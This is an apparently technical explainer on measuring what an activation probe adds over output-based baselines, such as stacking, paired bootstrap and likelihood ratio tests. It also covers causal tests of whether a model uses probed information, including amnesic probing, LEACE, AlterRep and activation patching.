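The simplest way to combine a baseline with activations is to concatenate their features and train one classifier on the result. This works in conditional probing because the baseline B and the activations H have the same length. It can fail badly when there are only a few baseline features and thousands of activation entries.

Kirin's probe reads 2,048 entries from each of three layers on each of four loops, or 24,576 numbers in total. The first version of the combined predictor added four baseline features, standardised all the columns and compressed them together with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The baseline features accounted for only 0.016% of the total variance across the 24,580 columns, so the compression almost entirely removed them. In the first 170 logic questions, they kept 0.011% of the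 weight.

As a result, the combined predictor scored the same as the probe alone. On the first set of answers cut at 48 tokens, both had an AUROC of 0.758, and the reported increase of 0.243 over token confidence was the difference between the probe alone and token confidence alone. This error understates the conditional gain whenever the baseline contains useful information that the probe lacks. Kirin later compressed only the activations and then added the baseline features, which gave the 0.734 above.

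Stacking avoids the problem by turning each source of information into a single score before combining them. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, used it as follows:

1. Split the data into five parts and set one aside for testing.
2. Divide the other four parts into three folds. For each source, train a logistic regression on two folds and score the third, until every training example has a score from a classifier that did not see it.
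3. Train a second logistic regression to combine these scores, once with the baseline's columns only and once with a further column for the probe.
4. Retrain the first-level classifiers on all four training parts, score the test part and combine the scores.
5. Repeat with each of the other parts as the test part.

The scores from the second step are called cross-fitted. Without cross-fitting, the combination would give the probe's scores far too much weight. With 3,584 activation entries and only 1,750 questions in one of the datasets, the probe could score its training examples almost perfectly just by memorising them.

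Stacking is also limited because the second-level regression only computes a weighted sum of scores. Whether "B" is the wrong answer depends on the combination of the question and the chosen option, which a weighted sum of a score for each cannot represent.

To keep near-copies out of the test data, Li and colleagues put all six answers to a recall prompt in the same fold.

### How certain is the gain?

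Both predictors are scored on the same test items, so a confidence interval for the gain should take this pairing into account. A paired bootstrap draws items from the test set with replacement, computes both AUROCs on the same draw and subtracts one from the other. After many draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Li and colleagues resampled whole prompts, keeping each prompt's answers together, and repeated this 20,000 times. Resampling individual answers would make the interval too narrow, because six answers to one prompt provide less evidence than one answer to each of six prompts.

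This interval treats the predictions as fixed, so it leaves out variation from training, which can affect whether a result looks significant. Kirin's plan did not specify how to break ties when assigning questions to folds, and the gain of 0.053 came from one order. Across 31 random orders, the gain ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of them.

Medical statisticians have argued for years about how to test whether a new marker, such as a protein in the blood, adds to known risk factors. One approach is to fit a regression with and without the marker and compare how well the two versions fit, usually with a likelihood ratio test. Another is to compare their AUROCs with the DeLong test, which divides the difference between the AUROCs by its standard error. Many studies reported both tests and got contradictory results. In one study of heart disease, the marker interleukin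 6 was significant in the regression (p = 0.03), but the rise in AUROC from 0.773 to 0.783 was not significant.

*One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) simulated studies with 500 patients, one existing predictor and one new marker. When the marker was useless, a test at the 5% level should have been significant in 5% of the simulations. The likelihood ratio test was significant at about that rate, but the DeLong test, which compares AUROCs, was significant in at most 0.6%. When the existing predictor and the marker were uncorrelated and both had a separation of 0.3, the likelihood ratio test detected the marker's contribution 90.5% of the time and the DeLong test 35.9% of the time. Vickers and colleagues concluded that comparing AUROCs has "vastly inferior statistical properties" and that testing the marker in the regression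 is enough.

Chen and colleagues replied that the simulation applied the DeLong test incorrectly. The test assumes that both models are fixed and that the test data are independent of the training data, but the simulation retrained the models each time and evaluated them on their own training data. When Chen and colleagues kept two equally good scores fixed and drew new test data, the DeLong test's false-positive rate was close to 5%. They also showed that if the markers are normally distributed, there is an exact test of AUROC about as powerful as the likelihood ratio test.

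Their reply shows that AUROC itself is not at fault, but it doesn't fully justify using the DeLong test for added value. Comparing two different scores of equal quality is not the same as comparing a baseline with an extended version of it. If the new marker is useless and gets a weight of zero, the two models rank every pair identically, so the difference in AUROC and its standard error are both zero. According to *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* (Cook, 2018), Demler and colleagues proved that the difference is not normally distributed in this case. They recommended using the DeLong method only to put an interval around the gain, after another test has shown that the marker contributes something. *Comparing ROC curves derived from regression models* (2013) also favors regression tests for determining whether a marker contributes.

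A likelihood ratio test on a probe's thousands of weights would be meaningless with only a few hundred examples. But it works if the trained probe is reduced to one score per example. On data that neither predictor was trained on, one can fit a logistic regression to the baseline's score, fit another to both scores, and compare their log losses. With natural logarithms, the test statistic is

2n × (average log loss with the baseline − average log loss with both),

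where n is the number of examples. If the examples are independent and the probe adds nothing, the statistic exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of cases. With 1,000 examples, an improvement of 0.003 bits per example is enough for significance. The test can therefore detect gains that are too small to matter, and it needs an estimate of the size beside it.

### Does AUROC miss real gains?

In *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction*, Cook (2007) argues that AUROC is too insensitive for choosing risk factors. Cook used data on 26,901 initially healthy women, followed for about ten years, to predict cardiovascular disease. A model with age, blood pressure and smoking had an AUROC of 0.76. Adding LDL cholesterol, an established and treatable cause of heart disease, raised the AUROC only to 0.77, although the likelihood ratio statistic was 18.6. Selecting variables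 by their effect on AUROC would therefore have excluded LDL cholesterol.

Cook explains that AUROC uses only the order of the predictions. A marker that triples the risk might raise one patient's ten-year estimate from 8% to 24%, which would change the recommended treatment, and another's from 1% to 3%, which would not. The same marker might have little effect on the ranking of the whole population.

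But a small change in AUROC can also correctly show that a probe adds little. Pepe and colleagues showed in *Limitations of the odds ratio* (2004) that a marker with an odds ratio of 3, which epidemiologists would consider a strong association, is a very poor classifier. Suppose the marker is positive in 10% of healthy people, which is odds of 1 to 9. In people with the disease, the odds are three times as high, or 1 to 3, so the marker identifies only 25% of them.

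If a probe only ranks conversations for review, a conditional AUROC gain near zero means it hardly improves the overall order. Log loss also matters when people read the scores as probabilities, because it depends on how accurate those probabilities are as well as how they rank the conversations. Cook's 2018 overview recommends starting with likelihood-based measures, such as log loss, and then asking separately whether the improvement would change any decision.

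Dissatisfaction with AUROC led medical researchers to propose the net reclassification improvement (NRI). It counts how often the new model moves a person's predicted risk in the right direction:

NRI = (share of cases moved up − share moved down) + (share of non-cases moved down − share moved up).

The original net reclassification improvement (NRI) counts a change in predicted risk only if it moves a case into another risk category, so the result depends on where the category boundaries lie. A later version counts any change. Critics have shown that both versions can indicate an improvement where there is none. A score is proper, as log loss is, if a forecaster can't improve it on average by stating anything other than the true probability. Hilden's objection, as Cook describes it, is that the NRI is not proper.

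The net reclassification improvement (NRI) can show a large improvement even when a new model adds no information. Suppose half of a population has a 10% risk and the other half a 30% risk, and the baseline predicts both correctly. The new model uses the same information but exaggerates the difference, predicting 5% and 60%. Three quarters of the cases come from the high-risk half, so predicted risk rises for 75% of cases and falls for 25%. Among non-cases, it falls for 56.25% and rises for 43.75%. If any change counts, the NRI is (0.75 − 0.25) + (0.5625 − 0.4375) = 0.625. The AUROC doesn't change, because the order is the same, and the average log loss gets worse, rising from 0.675 to 0.823 bits. A probe with many weights and few training examples tends to exaggerate in this way, so the NRI is a poor measure of what it adds.

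### Five blocks of output-side information

Li and colleagues measured the conditional gain of probes that detect a model's errors. They used two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and two cybersecurity tasks.

In the recall task, the model reads the name and description of an attack technique or a software weakness and has to give its identifier in one of two public catalogues. An answer counts as an error only if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real but wrong identifier doesn't count. Qwen gave 8,664 usable answers, and 8% of them were errors. In the multiple-choice task, the model picks one of four options, and Qwen was wrong on 18% of 1,750 questions.

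The baseline combines five blocks of output-side information:

- the answer itself, as a list of identifiers or an option letter;
- surface features such as length and format;
- the text of the answer, as TF-IDF counts;
- token probabilities, entropy and agreement among repeated samples, plus the model's stated confidence in the recall task;
- the prompt, also mainly as TF-IDF counts.

The probe is a logistic regression on activations from the layer 70% of the way through the network. Its input is the activation averaged over the identifier tokens in the recall task, and the activation at the answer letter in the multiple-choice task. Li and colleagues fixed the layer and the main analysis for Qwen before looking at the labels.

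| Model and task | Baseline | Probe alone | Both | Standalone difference | Conditional gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | −0.0451 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | −0.0564 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0094 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0451 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |
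| Llama, multiple choice, full response in baseline | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0227 | 0.0387 (0.0264 to 0.0515) |

The probe with the highest AUROC, 0.9438, adds the least to the baseline. In both models, the probe alone does better on the recall task than on the multiple-choice task, but it adds far less to the baseline on the recall task.

The last row shows how an incomplete baseline can exaggerate what a probe adds. The text block for multiple choice originally contained only the selected option. Qwen usually replied with a single letter, so this left out almost nothing. Llama usually wrote an explanation, with a median length of 886 characters, and the activation at the answer letter can reflect any explanation that comes before it. When Li and colleagues added the full response to the baseline, Llama's gain fell by a third, while the AUROC of the combined predictor hardly changed.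 Qwen's gain changed little, from 0.0289 to 0.0277.

Combining the blocks can also lower the baseline's AUROC. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, the block of token probabilities and sample agreement had an AUROC of 0.8256 alone, slightly more than all five blocks together. The probe's gain is 0.0289 over the five blocks but 0.0231 over that block alone. Li and colleagues anticipated this and allowed the baseline to fall at most 0.02 below its best block. They also applied a stricter check, which required the lower end of the gain's interval to exceed 0.02. Only Llama's multiple-choice gain passed, and it did so with either version of the baseline.

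They then tried to increase the gain from Qwen's activations. On the recall task, other classifiers and wider tuning gave gains between −0.0013 and 0.0024. The largest gain on this task came from turning each identifier into a sentence stating that it exists in the catalogue and training the probe on the model's activations for that sentence. This raised the probe's own AUROC from 0.9438 to 0.9780, but raised its gain over the baseline only from 0.0016 to 0.0043. The choice of classifier mattered more on the multiple-choice task. On the same activations, a small neural network gained 0.0045 and logistic regression gained 0.0289, so a low gain may also reflect a poorly fitted probe.

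A technical flaw also affected the recall gains. The program that computed Qwen's token-probability features dropped invalid values in nearly every answer. After Li and colleagues rebuilt the features, the recall gain rose from 0.0016 to 0.0028, still much smaller than the multiple-choice gain of 0.0273.

### Gains near the ceiling

If a baseline has an AUROC of 0.9889, adding a probe can raise it by at most 0.0111. *Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2012) found the same pattern in simulations of medical risk models, where a new marker improved accuracy less when the existing model was already accurate.

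Under the formula for normally distributed scores, the AUROC gain from a given probe shrinks sharply as the baseline improves. Consider a probe that has a separation (d) of 1, and so an AUROC of 0.76 alone, and whose score is independent of the baseline's within each class. Adding this probe increases d² by 1 whatever the baseline. It raises the AUROC of a chance-level baseline from 0.5 to 0.76, a gain of 0.26, but it raises a baseline of 0.898 only to 0.927 (a gain of 0.029) and one of 0.989 only to 0.992 (a gain of 0.003).

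The same conversion makes the two tasks look much more alike. If we treat the scores as normally distributed, the probe increases d² by 0.54 for Qwen and 0.50 for Llama on the recall task, and by 0.45 and 0.43 on the multiple-choice task, where Llama's baseline includes the full response. The probe also reduces the number of pairs in the wrong order by 14% for both models on the recall task, and by 16% for Qwen and 17% for Llama on the multiple-choice task. The recall intervals are wide on these measures, but the ceiling seems to account for most of the difference between the tasks.

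The highest achievable AUROC can also be below 1. If outcomes are partly random, even a predictor that gives the exact probability of each outcome will rank some pairs wrongly. Cook notes in the 2007 paper that if risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best possible AUROC for a perfectly calibrated model is 0.83. A model that samples its answers can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so a probe that uses only the start of the reasoning may have a similar limit.

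The recall baseline is strong mainly because of the identifiers themselves. A classifier given only the identifiers Qwen wrote reached 0.9826. The same identifiers occur in answers to many prompts, so the classifier may have memorised which ones are invented. Li and colleagues wanted to test on identifiers the classifiers had never seen, but they couldn't split the data that way because 99.2% of the answers were linked, directly or indirectly, by shared prompts or identifiers.

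As a substitute, they divided the identifiers into five blocks and tested on the block left out of training, using only that block's labels and activations. The baseline fell to 0.809, the probe alone reached 0.832, and adding the probe to the baseline gained about 0.03. This is a different prediction problem from the original, but the results suggest that the probe adds more when the baseline can't rely on memory. Neither result makes a strong case for deploying the probe, since a program that looks up the identifiers in the catalogue would find every error.

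### How a weaker baseline inflates the gain

Li and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the block of token probabilities and sample agreement. This was the only strong block on the multiple-choice task, and without it the baseline's performance on that task fell almost to chance.

| Multiple choice | Baseline | Both | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, all five blocks | 0.8198 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
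| Qwen, without that block | 0.5684 | 0.8251 | 0.2567 |
| Llama, all five blocks | 0.7465 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |
| Llama, without that block | 0.5595 | 0.7816 | 0.2221 |

Removing the token-probability and repeated-sample features made Qwen's conditional gain nine times as large, even though the combined predictor got worse. The baseline's score fell by 0.251 but the combined predictor's fell by only 0.024, because the probe supplied most of the missing information. The gain over the weaker baseline therefore includes everything the probe shares with the removed features. Ranking the two experiments by conditional gain would favor the one with the worse combined predictor, so Li and colleagues recommend reporting the baseline, the probe alone, the combination and the gain together.

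Kirin's results show the same dependence. On the second set of logic puzzles, the gain was 0.153 over token confidence alone and 0.053 once the baseline included six facts about the question. (Part of that drop may come from the correction to the combined predictor, which Kirin made at the same time.)

The multiple-choice gains of 0.029 and 0.039 may also be too high, because the baseline includes no model that can judge the answer from the text. For Qwen, the classifier on the selected option's text had an AUROC of 0.530, and the one on the question and all options had 0.578. Word counts can't determine whether an answer is right, and stacking keeps the question and the chosen option in separate scores. A language model given both together could use its knowledge of cybersecurity to assess the answer, and adding it to the baseline would probably reduce the probe's measured gain.

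## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A conditional gain shows that a probe adds information, but the model may not use that information. Suppose two entries of an activation, h₁ and h₂, both equal the label, and the later layers use only h₁. A probe on h₂ has an AUROC of 1, yet changing h₂ has no effect on the output. Because the two entries are identical in every recording, we have to change each one separately and run the later layers to find out which one the model uses.

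Testing whether a model uses the information a probe reads requires an intervention that changes that information and as little else as possible. It also requires a prediction of how the model's output will change. For example, if a model uses the number of the subject to choose a verb, switching that number from singular to plural inside the network should make the model choose a plural verb. Finally, the test needs controls, such as equally large changes in random directions, because almost any damage to the activations makes a network perform worse.

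### Models keep information they don't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task in which a property was useless and checked whether probes could still find it. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. From the 392,702 training pairs in the MultiNLI dataset, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it can't help a network choose the right answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same number of pairs drawn from the full dataset, where tense varies.

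The table gives the accuracy of probes for tense, where chance is 50%. The ranges cover four types of network.

| Word vectors at the start of training | Past tense only | Mixed tenses |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on other text | 78.4 to 82.8 | 80.4 to 82.9 |
| Random | 61.4 to 63.1 | 61.1 to 63.9 |

The probes did about equally well whether or not tense could have been useful in training. Most of their success came from the pretrained word vectors, which contained tense before the networks were trained on the task. Results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object. The program that sorted the sentences agreed with the probing benchmark's tense labels only 89% of the time, so the filtering probably missed some present-tense pairs.

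A synthetic task avoids this problem. The network reads two strings of letters and decides whether they begin with the same letter, a or b. The probe has to tell whether a string contains a c. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the c in four ways:

- Noise: into a random half of the strings.
- Uncorrelated: into first strings that begin with a, so that c goes along with the first letter but not with the answer.
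- Partial: into every string that begins with a, which makes c a partial clue to the answer.
- Full: into both strings whenever they begin with the same letter, so that c alone gives the answer away.

Probes detected the c well above chance in all four versions, even when it was pure noise. When Ravichander and colleagues made the network smaller, it solved the task equally well, but the probes became less accurate. A network with spare capacity apparently keeps irrelevant information because nothing in its training penalises this.

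### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from BERT's activations and measured how much worse BERT then became at predicting words. Their method of removal, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations of one layer.
2. Remove the probe's direction. For a single direction w of length 1, this replaces each activation h with h − (w · h)w, which gives every activation the same score on that probe.
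3. Train a new probe on the changed activations and remove its direction too. Continue until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the changed activations to the rest of the model and measure its accuracy.

One control removes the same number of random directions. Another gives the true label back to the model as an extra input and retrains the output layer. If the second control restores accuracy, the loss of the property is enough to explain the drop.

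The table shows results for BERT's last layer when BERT predicts words it can see in the input. With nothing removed, it gets 94% of them right. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
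| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance to the model (p = 0.87). In these six rows, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss of word accuracy is −0.09. Six properties are too few to exclude a moderate correlation, but the rows on phrases are enough to show that a model need not use a property that a probe can decode. Probes find phrase boundaries far more often than guessing would, yet BERT predicts words just as well after the boundaries are removed from its last layer. This result holds only for the last layer. In a version of the experiment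 with masked words, removing the ends of phrases did the most harm at layer 6.

The row on grammatical relations is much weaker evidence of use than it appears. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly all the information in them, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. When the words were hidden, both kinds of removal left an accuracy of 4.7%, so this result is no evidence of use by the paper's own rule.

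Coarse part of speech gives better evidence of use, because the errors also fit the hypothesis. When Elazar and colleagues removed it in the hidden-word version, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "a" and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT began to predict content words in place of function words, such as "rotate" instead of "and". Random removal left accuracy at 84% on determiners and 73% on conjunctions.

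### Erasing with a smaller change

A method that removes hundreds of directions is likely to remove other things too. *LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest change that stops a linear classifier from predicting a label. It starts from the theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, on log loss or any other convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient because, with a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss on the class's average activation. If all classes have the same average, the classifier therefore can't do better than it would by giving every example the same score.

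For two classes, let δ be the mean difference, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. If Σ has an inverse, the LEACE formula becomes

r(h) = h − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

LEACE shifts each activation along the difference between the two class means, by an amount that on average makes the means equal. For 18 part-of-speech labels in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still left the label slightly predictable.

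The layer where the effect appeared largest also depended on the method. When the *LEACE* paper repeated the part-of-speech experiment, INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also used INLP, but found the largest loss at layer 11 for visible words.

LEACE changes activations so little that it can erase a property at every layer of the same run. Erasing at every layer matters because later layers can reconstruct what an earlier erasure removed. The procedure fits an eraser to the first layer, passes the cleaned activations to the next layer, and repeats. In LLaMA-7B, erasing part of speech this way raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that also equalises the averages, but with larger changes, raised the loss to 3.24, which is worse than predicting words from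 their frequency alone (2.90). Judged by the increase in loss, the older method alone would make part of speech look more than twice as important.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, however, that a direction can have a high AUROC even when both classes have the same average along it. Suppose all negatives score 0, while three quarters of the positives score +1 and the rest score −3. Both classes average 0, but the AUROC is 0.75. Logistic regression would not find this direction, because using it would not lower the log loss below that of a constant guess. The model's later layers could still use it because they are nonlinear.

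### When the removal takes something else along

Amnesic probing removes whatever the probe has learned, including any confounds. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can learn a confound even when the activations contain a perfect signal for the label.

Suppose one entry of the activation holds a concept c and another holds the answer a to the model's task, each coded as +1 or −1, and the two always agree in the probe's training data. A probe on c alone classifies every example correctly with a margin of 1, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. A probe that weights both entries equally has a margin of √2. Training that maximizes the margin therefore produces the second probe, and logistic regression tends toward the same solution if it runs long enough on separable data.

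Removing that probe's direction turns every activation in which c and a agree into (0, 0). A model that reads only a then loses the information it needs on all these examples, although it never used the concept. Amnesic probing would lead us to conclude that it did. Removing random directions as a comparison doesn't expose the mistake, since in a large network this would barely change a. LEACE doesn't solve the problem either, because the class averages differ in both entries and it has to equalise both.

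Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that could not have learned to use the concept, because it had the same value in all their training examples. They then applied INLP using data in which the concept and the task were correlated. One classifier decided whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words. INLP reduced this classifier's accuracy to chance at every degree of correlation they tried, but not when the concept and the task were uncorrelated. The accuracy of two tweet classifiers fell below 60%.

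Stopping the removal early can make a classifier depend on the concept that the procedure was meant to remove. In a synthetic task with a strong correlation, Kumar and colleagues examined the classifier when its accuracy had just begun to drop. Changing the concept in the input moved its predictions by about 25%, more than before any removal.

### Completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) evaluated interventions on two measures. Completeness is how fully an intervention changes the property it targets, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. They measured both with validation probes trained on separate data in which the two properties under study were independent.

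The task was for BERT to choose a verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the other property was the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). Some interventions switched the subject's number between singular and plural, and others tried to remove it.

Completeness after a switch is p, the probability that the validation probe assigns to the intended number. After a removal, the probe should assign 0.5 to each number, so completeness is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|. The table shows results for the last layer, with each method at the strength that gave the best balance.

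| Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (linear switch) | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM (nonlinear switch) | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| INLP (linear removal) | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE (linear removal) | 0.30 | 0.78 |

After INLP removal, the nonlinear validation probes still assigned about 83% probability to one number on average. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes each activation to the other side of their boundary instead of onto it. In layers 1 to 9, the nonlinear switches gave a better balance than AlterRep.

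Canby and colleagues suggest that removal performs badly because every subject in an English sentence has a number. An activation with number removed corresponds to no possible input, so the validation probe was not trained on anything like it, and its confident prediction may be unreliable. The low completeness scores could therefore be partly a measurement artefact. But the rest of the model also receives these unfamiliar activations, so its errors after a removal may come from them instead of from the missing property.

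Switching also gives a sharper prediction, which is that BERT should choose the verb that fits the switched number. BERT originally chose the right verb 98.6% of the time. General damage would reduce this to about 50%, or chance, but most settings of AlterRep reduced it to close to zero, as predicted. This is good evidence that BERT's output depends on what AlterRep changes, although a selectivity of 0.72 means that the number of the other noun was changing too.

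This evidence comes from one task on an old model. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M, and reports perfect completeness for its new method.

### Why removal can have no effect

Suppose a model stores the label twice, as h₁ and h₂, each +1 or −1, and its answer is the sign of h₁ + h₂. Setting either entry to zero leaves the sign unchanged, so either experiment alone would suggest that the model doesn't use that entry. But setting both to zero makes the sum zero, so the model has no answer.

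Transformers can hold many such copies, because the same information can be present at several token positions and in forms that a linear probe misses. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points for visible words. Erasing the information at every layer, as in the LLaMA experiment, is one way to deal with this.

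An experiment can also fail because it removes the wrong direction. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether models trained on text and images use visual information in text-only puzzles. They computed the mean difference between a model's representations of text and of images, then removed that direction while the model worked on the puzzles.

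The test gave a positive result in Chameleon-7B, with thorough controls. Removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on puzzles about navigating a space by 27.6 percentage points and raised it by 5.6 on puzzles about logical expressions. Adding part of the removed signal back one layer later recovered 8 of the lost points. Removing any of 101 random directions had a smaller effect, as did removing directions that accounted for as much of the activations' squared length. In LLaMA-7B, a related model trained only on text, removing the same direction lowered navigation accuracy by only 2 points.

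In the larger Chameleon-30B, the same method found nothing in 19 combinations of layers and strengths. Zhang and colleagues then recomputed the direction using real images, processed normally. Its cosine similarity with the old direction was only about 0.4 to 0.6, and removing it from the middle layers lowered navigation scores 33.2 points more than logic scores. Without the second attempt, the study would have reported that the larger model doesn't use this information.

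In BAGEL, another model in the study, a probe limited to a single direction reached 73% accuracy, but removing that direction did not harm performance on spatial puzzles more than on others. Removing 16 directions from the same pathway lowered scores by 19.7 points on spatial puzzles and 32.3 on the controls. The model may not use the spatial information in that pathway, or the information may be too entangled with other abilities for this method to isolate.

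### Activation patching in a model that counts

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another, so every inserted activation is one that the model itself produced. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used it on a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The model computes its answer from an extra token, called CLS, which collects information from the patches. They trained the model to count between 1 and 10 black shapes on a grid, and it made no errors on the training or test images.

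The model outputs 2 for an image with two shapes, A and B, and 1 for a copy without B. Huang and Chang moved activations from one run to the other at the same position and layer, and checked whether the output changed to match the run the activations came from. They also trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens.

| | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
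| Moving B's token, or the empty patches in its place | changes the count | no change | no change |
| Moving A's token | no change | changes the count | no change |
| Probe on the token of a shape | low accuracy | rising, but still weak | above 90% |
| Moving the CLS token | no change | no change | changes the count |
| Probe on the CLS token | low accuracy | above 90% | above 90% |

The early result for B is unsurprising, since moving its token amounts to adding or deleting a shape. Moving A's token is more informative because A is in both images. In the middle layers, moving A's token from the two-shape image into the one-shape image made the model count 2. The token must therefore carry information about the rest of the image, although a probe can hardly read the count from it.

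In the final layers the situation is reversed, and a probe can read the count from A's token but moving the token does not change the answer. At the output of the last layer, this follows from the model's design, because the answer comes from the CLS token and no attention step remains to carry information there from A. The design does not guarantee the same result in the layers just before that. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention has by then stopped carrying the count from the shapes to the CLS token. They also suggest that in the middle layers attention is still writing to the CLS token and overrides whatever a patch puts there.

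Redundant copies of the count could also explain part of the null result. By the final layers, the tokens of other shapes and of the background contain the count too, so the model could still read it from them after a patch to A. Replacing every token except CLS at once would test this.

### How a weakly decodable activation can matter

A token can influence the count without containing the exact number. Huang and Chang also tried an image with three shapes and a copy with only one of them. Moving that shape's token from the full image to the copy at layers 7 and 8 raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. The token seems to hold something like "there are more shapes than this one". That information does little to help a probe identify the exact count out of ten, but it is enough to raise the model's answer by one. Patches also moved the answer toward the source image's count across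 20 pairs of images.

A probe on a single token can also miss most of the information when it is spread across many tokens. Suppose 16 tokens each give an independent, normally distributed score that separates two classes with an AUROC of 0.64. The sum of these scores has an AUROC of 0.92, and attention can add up all 16. The model may also store the information in a nonlinear form that its later layers can decode but a linear probe can't.

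Patching a whole token replaces all 768 entries of its activation, so a changed answer shows that the model uses something in the token at that layer, but not whether it uses the information the probe reads. Testing that would require changing the activation only along the probe's direction, and a direction that works well for reading information may not work well for steering the model.

### The same dispute in brain imaging

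Neuroscientists have argued about this inference for years. They train classifiers on patterns of brain activity to tell, for example, which of two pictures a person is looking at, and they usually treat successful decoding as strong evidence of what the activity represents. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this interpretation the "decoder's dictum". They argue that it is false and that decodability is a poor guide to what the brain represents, although they think a better version of the inference is possible.

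*Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation that decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. Decoding succeeded because a systematic mapping connects the two systems, even though they write numbers differently. A successful decoder therefore doesn't show that the brain uses the coding scheme the experimenter had in mind.

*Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) defends decoding as a way to find out what information a brain region contains. It adds that if the decoder is linear, the information is in a format that later neurons could plausibly read in a single step.

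But the argument shows only that later neurons could read the information. Brain scans record activity without changing it, so they can't show whether any neurons actually read it. In the counting model, where activity can be changed, the late tokens of the shapes hold the count in a similarly readable format, but replacing them doesn't change the answer.

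## Why the best direction for reading is often not the best for steering

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs to change what the model does. Researchers often take that direction from a probe. However, a probe's weights specify how to combine the entries of an activation into a score, not how to change those entries to steer the model. If a probe separates true statements from false ones, adding its weights to an activation may therefore not make the model more truthful. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) calls this mismatch a "predict/control discrepancy" and cites several earlier studies that found one.

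### Probe weights and activation patterns

Suppose an activation has two units. Unit 1 holds the label y, which is +1 or −1, plus some noise n. Unit 2 holds the same noise and nothing else:

x₁ = y + n, x₂ = n.

| Label | Noise | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| −1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Unit 1 alone predicts the label poorly because its noise is larger than its signal. Its value is 3 for one of the negatives and −1 for one of the positives. Subtracting unit 2 cancels the noise and leaves exactly the label, so the best linear probe has the weights (1, −1). Half of the probe's weight is on a unit that has no information about the label.

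Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use this example to warn against treating classifier weights as a map of the brain. In their version, one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat and the other picks up only the heartbeat. They call the weights a filter and the way the signal appears across the sensors its activation pattern. Here the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). Someone building a device that paralysed patients control with brain activity needs a good filter, but a surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern and could remove the wrong tissue by relying on the weights. In another of their examples, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to a sensor with no information about the label as to the informative one.

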